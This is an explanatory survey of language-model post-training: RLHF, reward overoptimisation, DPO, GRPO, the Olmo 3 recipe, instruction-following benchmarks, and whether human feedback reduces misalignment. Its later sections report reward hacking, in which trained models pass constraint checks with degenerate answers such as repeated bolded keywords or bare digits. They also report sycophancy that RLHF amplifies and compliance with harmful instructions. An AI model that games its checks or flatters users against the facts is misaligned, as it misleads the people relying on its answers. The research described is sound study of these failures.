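Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results at 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

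Random error in the reward model does not fully explain these results. Suppose the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing answers with a high learned score would then raise the true score by half as much as the learned score on average, and selecting more strongly would never lower the true score. Because the true score did fall, Gao and colleagues infer that the noise must have a different form or that other failures are involved. One obvious candidate is a systematic error like the preference for length, which a policy can exploit indefinitely.

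"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, at a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was no better with the KL penalty than without it. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending the training early would. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to its training settings. If the result holds, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't help training separate real improvements from false ones.

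Developers then have to decide how far to let the policy drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how this depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested how good a response each small model could select from 8,192 candidates, on 128 new prompts. The best true score the small models could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

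According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double it, leaving constants aside, and would raise the best attainable improvement by about 41 per cent. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, since a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model about as well. Aouad and colleagues collected no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted the reference model's answers instead of training a policy. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

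In *Over Optimization*, part of his online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert calls the problem unavoidable because a learned reward is at best correlated with what users want. Larger preference datasets can delay the decline in quality, but developers still have to check the policy against something other than its own reward model.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts can also weaken abilities that those prompts do not test, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Without the pretraining term, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including those for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French into English. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models that had not had this training.

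Mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop in performance on every test. The model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation. Raters liked its answers about as much as those of the version trained without pretraining text, so the improvement came with little loss of helpfulness.

A stronger KL penalty was not a substitute for the pretraining term. Increasing β substantially lowered the reward, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference model made little difference. The penalty probably fell short because it only measures drift on customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term directly trains the model on other kinds of text.

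Training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used in GPT-3's original training. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion calculations a second. These figures leave out raters' time, but Ouyang and colleagues put the total cost, including data collection and experimental runs, at a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3.

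### Direct preference optimization

PPO takes little compute compared with pretraining but is complicated to run. It uses four models (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), and the policy has to keep generating new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of preference data.

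It comes from reading the ideal solution backwards. If π* is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z, then the reward is

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Calculating Z would require adding up the weights of every possible answer, which is impossible in practice. But the Bradley-Terry model, which links rewards to raters' choices, uses only the difference between two rewards. Since Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, it cancels out of that difference. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the third answer has a log ratio of ln(0.373/0.1) = 1.32 and the first has ln(0.353/0.7) = −0.68. These log ratios differ by 2, the same as the difference between the two answers' rewards.

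DPO therefore puts the policy's own log ratios where the reward model's scores used to be:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) ), where m = β ln( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − β ln( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin m is zero and the policy's implied prediction for every pair is 50 per cent. Training then widens m, as reward-model training widens the gap between two scores. DPO and RLHF would reach the same ideal policy if they had unlimited data and the policy could represent any set of probabilities.

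DPO and PPO can differ in practice. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer drops from 10 to 8 per cent and the rejected one from 10 to 2 per cent, the margin grows, and the lost probability goes to other answers that may be worse than either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) mentions research that found such shifts to unintended outputs. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while PPO learns from scores for the policy's current answers.

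Removing the reward model does not eliminate over-optimisation either. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which quality also rose and then fell under DPO-type training. The errors come from limited preference data, which DPO uses just as directly as a reward model does.

### AI judges and verifiable rewards

The preferences in these equations don't have to come from people. A language model can compare two outputs instead, guided by written instructions. These may be general principles, as in the constitutional AI method that Anthropic described in 2022, or a rubric, which lists the criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. A model used this way is cheap and applies the same instructions to millions of answers. But it also has its own biases, and a policy trained on its comparisons can exploit them as it would exploit a reward model's.

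For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct, whether code passes its tests, or whether a text stays within a word limit. The resulting score, called a verifiable reward, is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe training on such rewards as the dominant way to improve reasoning in language models. But a program can't check whether a story is moving, and a correct final answer may follow from bad reasoning.

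Training on verifiable rewards often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value model with an average. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, and two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

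Many developers keep a KL penalty in this training, but some apply it incorrectly. They estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and Shah and colleagues show that an estimate can be accurate on average yet produce the wrong parameter updates. PPO, as used in InstructGPT, subtracts the log ratio from the reward, which gives the correct update on average. If the log ratio is put directly into the training loss instead, its contribution to the update averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without limiting drift. The version commonly used in GRPO trained stably in Shah and colleagues' experiments but does not optimise the intended objective. When they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, the versions with correct updates performed better, including on science questions outside the training data.

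### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data and intermediate models for its Olmo models, so they show how these methods fit together. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages of post-training, adopted from the institute's earlier Tülu 3 project: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps this order for both its Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and its Instruct models, which answer directly.

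The table follows the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. Most of the figures come from Karouzos and colleagues, and the breakdown of the preference data comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

| Stage | Data | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | About 2.3 million examples | Solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
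| Supervised fine-tuning on general tasks | About 2.2 million examples | Several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 |
| DPO | 125,000 pairs | A rule that treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's |
| DPO | 125,000 pairs | GPT-4.1, judging answers from a pool of 23 open models |
| DPO | 10,000 pairs | Artificial conversations with several turns |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Verifiable rewards |

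The reinforcement learning stage uses a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The penalty is less necessary when the reward is a fixed check, because there is no learned reward model whose mistakes the policy can exploit. But without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the reference model in ways the check ignores, such as style.

InstructGPT relied far more on people. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in its supervised stage, many with answers written by contractors, and people ranked all the outputs used to train the reward model. In Olmo 3's preference data, a rule or an AI judge determined the preferred answer in at least 250,000 of the 260,000 pairs, and automatic checks supplied the reward in the final stage. Strictly speaking, little or none of Olmo 3's recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

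People still influence the result indirectly. They wrote much of the text the base model was trained on, decided which answers count as correct, and chose the rule and the judge. OpenAI, which made GPT-4.1, had been training models on raters' preferences for years, so some of those preferences probably reached Olmo 3 through GPT-4.1's judgements and example answers.

Olmo 3 is one open project, and commercial developers can collect human feedback on a scale that a non-profit cannot. Lambert suggests that these developers may learn from what users do, such as asking for a new answer, closing the page or replying angrily. The published recipe still shows that a developer can complete every stage of modern post-training without asking people to compare the model's outputs. Differences between Olmo 3 and its base model are therefore evidence about post-training in general, and cannot by themselves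 show what human feedback does.

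## What following a prompt means, and how much human feedback improved it

Researchers who measure how well a model follows prompts may check whether an output meets the constraints stated in the prompt, judge whether it does what the user meant, or ask raters whether they prefer it to another output. RLHF trains only on raters' preferences, so it makes a model better at meeting constraints or doing what the user meant only where raters prefer outputs that do so.

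### Constraints, intentions and preferences

Suppose the manager of an animal shelter types: "In two sentences, why do cats purr? It's for a sign by the door." The manager wants two short, informative sentences. A program that counts sentences would accept a two-sentence answer that cats purr for many reasons and that these reasons are fascinating, but the manager could not use it. The program would also accept two accurate sentences of sixty words each, which would be too long for a sign. A rater who compares answers on a screen and has no sign to fill may well prefer a paragraph explaining that cats purr when they are content but also when they are hurt or frightened, and that kittens purr while feeding, although it breaks the only explicit constraint.

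If enough raters choose a paragraph over an answer that keeps to the prompt's sentence limit, RLHF makes the policy more likely to ignore such limits. Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions to keep raters' choices closer to what users wanted. Raters had to favour answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly, and mark down long or rambling answers. They had to recognise that someone who types only the opening of a story about a wise frog wants the rest of the story. If a user asked for a polite reply to an email, the output was not supposed to include invented details, such as that the user was free next weekend. An email to Socrates could include invented context, because the task plainly calls for it.

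Raters also filled in a form for each output, ticking boxes for whether it met the constraints in the prompt and whether it had failed to attempt the right task, and scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7. They then ranked the outputs. The form recorded constraints separately from preferences, but it couldn't show whether a rater had correctly guessed what the user intended.

### InstructGPT's results

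The main comparison used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Raters preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons (±3 points), and to those of few-shot GPT-3 in 71 per cent (±4 points). They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the few-shot prompt. On these customers' prompts, a modest amount of post-training therefore improved the outputs more, in the raters' judgement, than making the model over a hundred times larger.

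The prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The raters may also have favoured InstructGPT, since it was trained on their choices. But the second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Both groups worked for OpenAI, so users in general may not agree with them.

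The researchers also compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, such as classifying texts and answering questions, with an instruction attached to each task. They fine-tuned separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent. The two versions did about as well as few-shot GPT-3.

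The probable reason is that the collections did not match what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The comparison with FLAN and T0 therefore mostly shows the value of training on the kinds of prompts that people write, and it can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

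Raters judged that InstructGPT met explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3, and less often failed to attempt the right task. It also invented fewer facts in tasks such as summarising. The researchers had to pool models of different sizes to get enough data for these judgements, so the constraint result is less precise than the overall preference result.

Prompt-following also extended beyond the prompts that raters had judged. More than 96 per cent of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, which GPT-3 rarely did without careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues observed this informally but did not measure it. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. It then did the right task but missed a requirement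 too obvious for the user to state.

InstructGPT struggled with prompts that contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble writing a summary in a set number of sentences. When a question assumed something false, it sometimes answered as if the assumption were true. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state, before adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

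### How tests score prompt-following now

Researchers now use automatic tests to measure how well models meet constraints like the ones InstructGPT struggled with. IFEval, released in 2023, contains 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. A short program checks whether each output meets them. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80 per cent, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

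Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that high IFEval scores largely reflect practice on its 25 constraint types. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question or putting every third or fifth word in French. They took the underlying requests from real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request. The strict score is based on the output exactly as the model wrote it, while the loose score allows for extras such as an introductory line or bold type. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50 per cent.

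Scores have since risen, but unevenly. In November 2026, *IFBench Benchmark*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked xAI's Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3 per cent. In May 2026, the Allen Institute for AI, which created IFBench, reported that scores clustered by developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9 per cent, while three leading Claude models from Anthropic scored between 54.3 and 58.6 per cent, although one of them ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' general capability index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, which does little to improve instruction following.

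A simple program can't check many of the things users ask for, such as a friendly tone. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write 1,645 conversations and a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each. An AI judge checks the final output against the rubric, and the output passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 averaged 77.9 per cent across the test's three categories. It passed 86.9 per cent of single prompts with many instructions, but only 73.9 per cent of conversations where earlier instructions still applied. The test is deliberately hard, because the experts kept only conversations in which a model had made a mistake.

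*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of scoring. It inserts constraints at different points in a conversation and scores only the final output, which must satisfy all of them. Programs check one to three constraints from IFBench in one half of the test, while mostly AI judges check criteria such as tone, audience or persona in the other. To rule out impossible tasks, the researchers kept only those that a strong model had solved within eight attempts.

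| Test | Contents | How it scores an output | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (2023) | 541 prompts, 25 constraint types | Program | Near 100% |
| IFBench (2025) | 300 prompts, 58 constraint types | Program | 83.3%, Grok 4.3 |
| AdvancedIF (2025) | 1,645 conversations, up to 20 criteria each | One AI judge; all criteria must pass | 77.9%, GPT-5 |
| ComplexIF, format constraints (2026) | 1,245 conversations, 1 to 3 constraints each | Program; all constraints must pass | 48.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
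| ComplexIF, criteria of meaning and style (2026) | 1,471 conversations, 1 to 20 criteria each | Mainly three AI judges, averaged; all criteria must pass | 76.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 |

The ComplexIF scores may not be the best that current models could achieve, because the 14 models Xu and colleagues tested included none from xAI, whose models lead on IFBench, and none of OpenAI's proprietary models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage in the second half of the test because it wrote the tasks, helped select them, and was one of the three judges.

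Prompts with several constraints are harder to follow than prompts with one, mainly because the model has more chances to fail. On the half scored by programs, the average pass rate fell from 33.4 per cent with one constraint to 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three, although the share of individual constraints that models met hardly changed. The same applies to criteria of meaning and style, which averaged 6.8 per task. Models met 90.6 per cent of these criteria. If meeting each one were independent of the others, a model would meet all seven in a task only about half the time. Actual pass rates ranged from 53.0 to 76.5 per cent.

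Models did not appear to forget earlier instructions in these conversations, since they met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the latest one. Conversations in the half scored by programs had four to ten user turns. But in the 1,400 longer conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), which have 50 turns each, accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent between the first and last turns, even when the model had only one constraint to follow.

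Models follow constraints better when they reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, rose from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent on the format constraints, though it produced several times as much text. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before answering.

A model's score depends on which AI judge grades it. When Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same outputs, a model's pass rate varied by 7.1 points on average, although all three ranked the models almost identically. A score of 75 per cent from one judge is therefore hard to compare with 70 per cent from another.

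### Demonstrations or preferences

InstructGPT learned from raters' example answers before it learned from their preferences, so its 85 per cent win rate over GPT-3 reflects both kinds of training. To see what the preferences added, Ouyang and colleagues compared it with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the examples. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4 per cent of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much each stage contributed. A win rate of 85 per cent corresponds to a lead in score of 1.73, and 73.4 per cent to a lead of 1.02. On that scale, the example answers account for about 0.72 of the improvement over GPT-3 and RLHF for about 1.02, or nearly 60 per cent. But these figures shouldn't be taken too precisely. The same calculation, applied to the 71 per cent win rate over few-shot GPT-3, would place few-shot GPT-3 slightly above the supervised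 model, whereas the researchers found the opposite order. RLHF also used more prompts than the supervised stage, so some of its advantage may have come from additional data.

*LIMA* (2023) challenged the need for so much post-training. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, while alignment training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough, so the project collected just 1,000 prompts with answers, some from question-and-answer websites and some written by hand. The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, but all the answers had the style of a helpful assistant.

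According to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the resulting model's outputs equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. This is a strong result for so few examples, but people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57 per cent. Overall preference is also weak evidence of whether a model can meet several exact constraints.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further and tried to get an assistant's behaviour from a base model without changing its parameters. Its method, URIAL, puts suitable examples in the prompt, much as Askell and colleagues had done with their fictional conversations. The paper also argues that LIMA's results support the hypothesis only indirectly. It proposes finding where training changed the model's behaviour by comparing the probabilities that a base model and its post-trained version give each token.

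Later researchers accepted part of the argument. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that LIMA and URIAL showed that simple methods can partly align a model, but not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters offered different kinds of evidence, by training on few examples, changing few parameters, or using prompts alone. Critics replied that on many tasks a model keeps improving through a great deal of post-training. Both sides can be right, since a base model may need little help to act as an assistant but much more to do every task as well as it could.

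The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 project helps separate the effects of different kinds of training, because Pyatkin and colleagues report scores for an 8-billion-parameter model after each stage. The scores include results on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then DPO on preference data | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
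| Then verifiable rewards on several kinds of task (released Tülu 3) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version, then verifiable rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Training on demonstrations alone gave this model most of its final score on IFEval. Preference data added 8.3 points there and 4.8 on IFBench, but nearly tripled the score on AlpacaEval 2. It therefore helped most on the benchmark that itself depends on preference, and less on those that test exact constraints. These figures come from DPO and a recent open model, so they may not apply to the RLHF that OpenAI used in 2022. Still, InstructGPT showed a similar contrast. Raters preferred its outputs much more often, but it continued to struggle with prompts that set several constraints.

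### Training on checks and checklists

The bottom row of the table shows the effect of training directly on constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary requests, added up to six automatically checkable constraints to each, and rewarded the model for those it met. They wrote 29 new constraint types for training and used the 25 from IFEval. None of these appears in IFBench, so the rise in the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent shows that the skill carried over to unfamiliar constraints. The score on IFBench constraints about individual words rose from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent.

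They also tested whether the advantage came from reinforcement learning or just from the checking programs. They used the programs to build preference data, pairing an answer that met every constraint with one that did not. Starting from the DPO version of Tülu and using the same prompts, DPO on this data produced an IFEval score of 79.67, while GRPO with verifiable rewards produced 89.65. The gap on IFBench was much smaller, with 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO. Reinforcement learning could also use prompts for which the researchers had no answer that met every constraint, and so no preferred answer for DPO.

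A model can learn to meet constraints without demonstrations or preferences. When Pyatkin and colleagues applied the same training directly to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, it reached 87.8 per cent on IFEval and 53.7 per cent on IFBench. But it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so it was still a very poor general assistant.

Checklists extend this approach to instructions that a program can't check. A model breaks a request into yes-or-no questions, and an AI judge, sometimes helped by code, answers them for each output. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) presents 130,000 instructions with automatically written checklists. Its method turns the answers into scores, ranks outputs by those scores, and trains the model on the resulting preferences. This raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, by 5.4 per cent on FollowBench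 and 6.9 per cent on InFoBench, two tests of prompt-following, and by 6.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, a test of general assistance. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise by about 3 points.

He et al. used rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained one model to write rubrics as human experts do and another to judge outputs against them. They also added criteria to discourage outputs that exploited the judge. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.7 percentage points on AdvancedIF.

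Programs and AI judges seem to complement each other. *VerIF* (2025) describes a training method that uses code to check constraints such as length, and a language model to check constraints on content and style. A model trained with the full method scored 84.5 per cent on IFEval, compared with 74.7 per cent without the language model's checks, even though IFEval itself uses only code. The trained model also improved on most constraint types absent from its training data.

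None of these methods relies directly on people's comparisons of outputs. Human feedback made chatbots broadly responsive to requests, but much of the recent progress in following exact constraints came from other kinds of reward.

### Passing the check and missing the point

Counting the words in a response doesn't show whether they answer the question. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords, and at least six highlighted passages. A model trained on verifiable rewards repeated the keywords in bold over and over and wrote nothing about the shop.

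Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in leading models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one IFBench request without its constraint, AI judges scored the answer 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the answer, the model returned little more than "No." and the digits from 0 to 4. This passed the program's check, but the judges gave it 2 out of 10. Among the leading models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers to the underlying requests.

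Training on the checks can make this worse. Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 models before and after their final stage of training, which includes verifiable rewards for meeting constraints. All three met more constraints afterwards, but their answer quality fell. That stage also included other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers then trained five smaller models with constraint rewards alone. On average, these models met the constraints in 44.9 per cent of IFBench prompts, up from 27.0 per cent, while their answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

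Some of that fall doesn't reflect a fault in the model. The judges saw the request without the constraints, so they could mark down an answer for something the user had asked for. Some constraints also make any answer strange, and even a skilled writer couldn't produce a normal recipe without using the same word twice. But giving the digits from 0 to 4 instead of an answer is a real failure, because nobody who adds a constraint about numbers wants that.

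Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the reward leaves out. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the answer, then

P(y | x, c) = P(c | y, x) × P(y | x) / P(c | x)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the whole prompt. P(c | y, x) measures whether the answer meets the constraints, and P(y | x) measures how plausible it is as an answer to the request alone. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A proper explanation containing five numbers and a bare list of five numbers both pass the check, so the program gives them the same reward. They differ only in P(y | x), because a bare list is a very unlikely response to a request for an explanation.

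Rewarding a high P(y | x) directly also fails, because the policy learns to repeat predictable phrases. The researchers' method, CALIF, instead sets an acceptable range of likelihoods for each prompt. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The same model then calculates each answer's per-token likelihood given only the request, and these two values usually mark the bottom and top of the range. During training, an answer within the range that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus. An answer below the range earns only the ordinary reward for constraints, and one above it earns nothing.

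With CALIF, average answer quality was 4.59, slightly better than before training. But the share of prompts whose constraints the models met rose only to 34.6 per cent, so avoiding the loss of quality meant losing more than half of the gain. The models also did better than their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on rubric-based tests, while models trained on constraint checks alone did so in only 14.

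Other researchers separately check whether the answer serves the purpose of the instruction. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes a model that extracts the intention behind an instruction and checks whether the answer fulfils it. An answer earns a reward only if it passes both this check and the ordinary ones.

Pyatkin and colleagues instead brought back a reward model trained on preferences. An answer that met some of its constraints earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point if not. Training with constraint rewards alone had lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding the reward model raised it to 31.6, recovering most of the lost general quality. But the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 under constraint rewards alone, so most of the progress on unfamiliar constraints was lost.

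## Whether training on human approval reduces misalignment

OpenAI adopted RLHF to narrow the gap between what language models do and what people intend. Better prompt-following narrows part of that gap, but a model can do exactly what a prompt asks and still invent facts, flatter the user or help with something harmful. Anyone who expects RLHF to reduce these problems too has to accept four premises:

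1. People recognise the behaviour they intend when they see it.
2. Their approval tracks that behaviour, so the outputs they prefer are the ones they meant to get.
3. A reward model extends their approval correctly to cases that nobody has judged.
4. A model trained on that reward acquires the intended behaviour, and not merely a skill at winning approval.

### InstructGPT's truthfulness, toxicity and bias

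Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on truthfulness and harm as well as on raters' preferences. Their clearest result on truthfulness came from tasks such as summarising a passage, where the output should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT added other information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper's introduction says it did so about twice as often, but the detailed results call the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT tended to give uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods, and GPT-3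 was worse at this.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3 had neither RLHF nor training on demonstrations. One reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that the supervised model invented facts less often than the models trained with RLHF, at least at the largest size. So RLHF may have contributed little to the fall from 41 to 21 per cent.

The toxicity results depended on the instructions in the prompt. The researchers had the models continue passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that often lead to rude or hateful continuations. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the instruction was to be toxic, InstructGPT's text was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The supervised model was the least toxic, but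 raters liked its continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or degenerate.

InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, was no less biased than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests made of paired sentences. An unbiased model would give both sentences in a pair the same probability. InstructGPT did worse when it was told to be respectful. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that instructions made the model more certain of its outputs, whether or not they were stereotypical.

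InstructGPT had come to follow instructions more closely, so it was more polite or nastier when asked to be, as one would expect from preference data in which raters put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues call the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. Their standard for alignment includes harmlessness, so following such instructions is a failure of alignment even though the user got exactly what they intended.

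### Premise 1: people recognise the behaviour they intend

Raters can recognise a backflip or a clear summary by looking at it, but whether a text causes harm often depends on how someone uses it. Early in the InstructGPT project, raters judged whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation. A hateful paragraph would be harmful coming from a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone building a program that detects hateful text.

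The researchers replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether an output gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Raters can usually answer these from the text alone, but an output can pass all these checks and still do harm in a setting the raters could not see.

Raters also lack the knowledge to judge some outputs. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip these. That is better than having them guess, but it leaves the least preference data on specialised subjects, where ordinary users are also least able to notice a mistake. Developers can hire experts for these subjects, as He and colleagues did for their rubrics. Experts cost more and can judge more tasks, but hiring them does not help where they cannot judge the output either.

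### Premise 2: their approval tracks that behaviour

People can recognise a correct answer and still prefer another. The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or feels even against the facts or sound judgement. Someone who mentions a mistaken belief in a question presumably wants to know the truth, but may also enjoy being told they are right.

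*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, looked for a cause of sycophancy in the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. The researchers labelled the responses for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters favoured truthful responses, but they also somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs and biases. Such a match was consistently among the best predictors of their choices.

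Later work narrows this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The differences were often largest when agreeing with the user was appropriate. Preference data therefore favors agreement in some cases, but it does not uniformly favor flattery.

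Users may still reward flattery in other ways. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted a sycophantic model's competence and integrity more. A developer that measures success by users' trust has a reason to keep such a model, whatever its raters prefer.

### How training amplifies agreement

Raters' slight preference for agreement can cause a large change in a model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the ideal policy, which reweights the reference model's answers by exp(reward/β).

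Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose every answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. Training then changes the probability of agreeing by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀

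Agreement becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the reference model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for every agreeing answer and 0.5 for every correction. With β = 1, the ideal policy agrees 41 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it agrees 76 per cent of the time. If the reference model agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the ideal policy under the same weak penalty would agree 7 per cent of the time. The same reward therefore produces less sycophancy in a model that already reliably gives the right answer regardless of the user's opinion.

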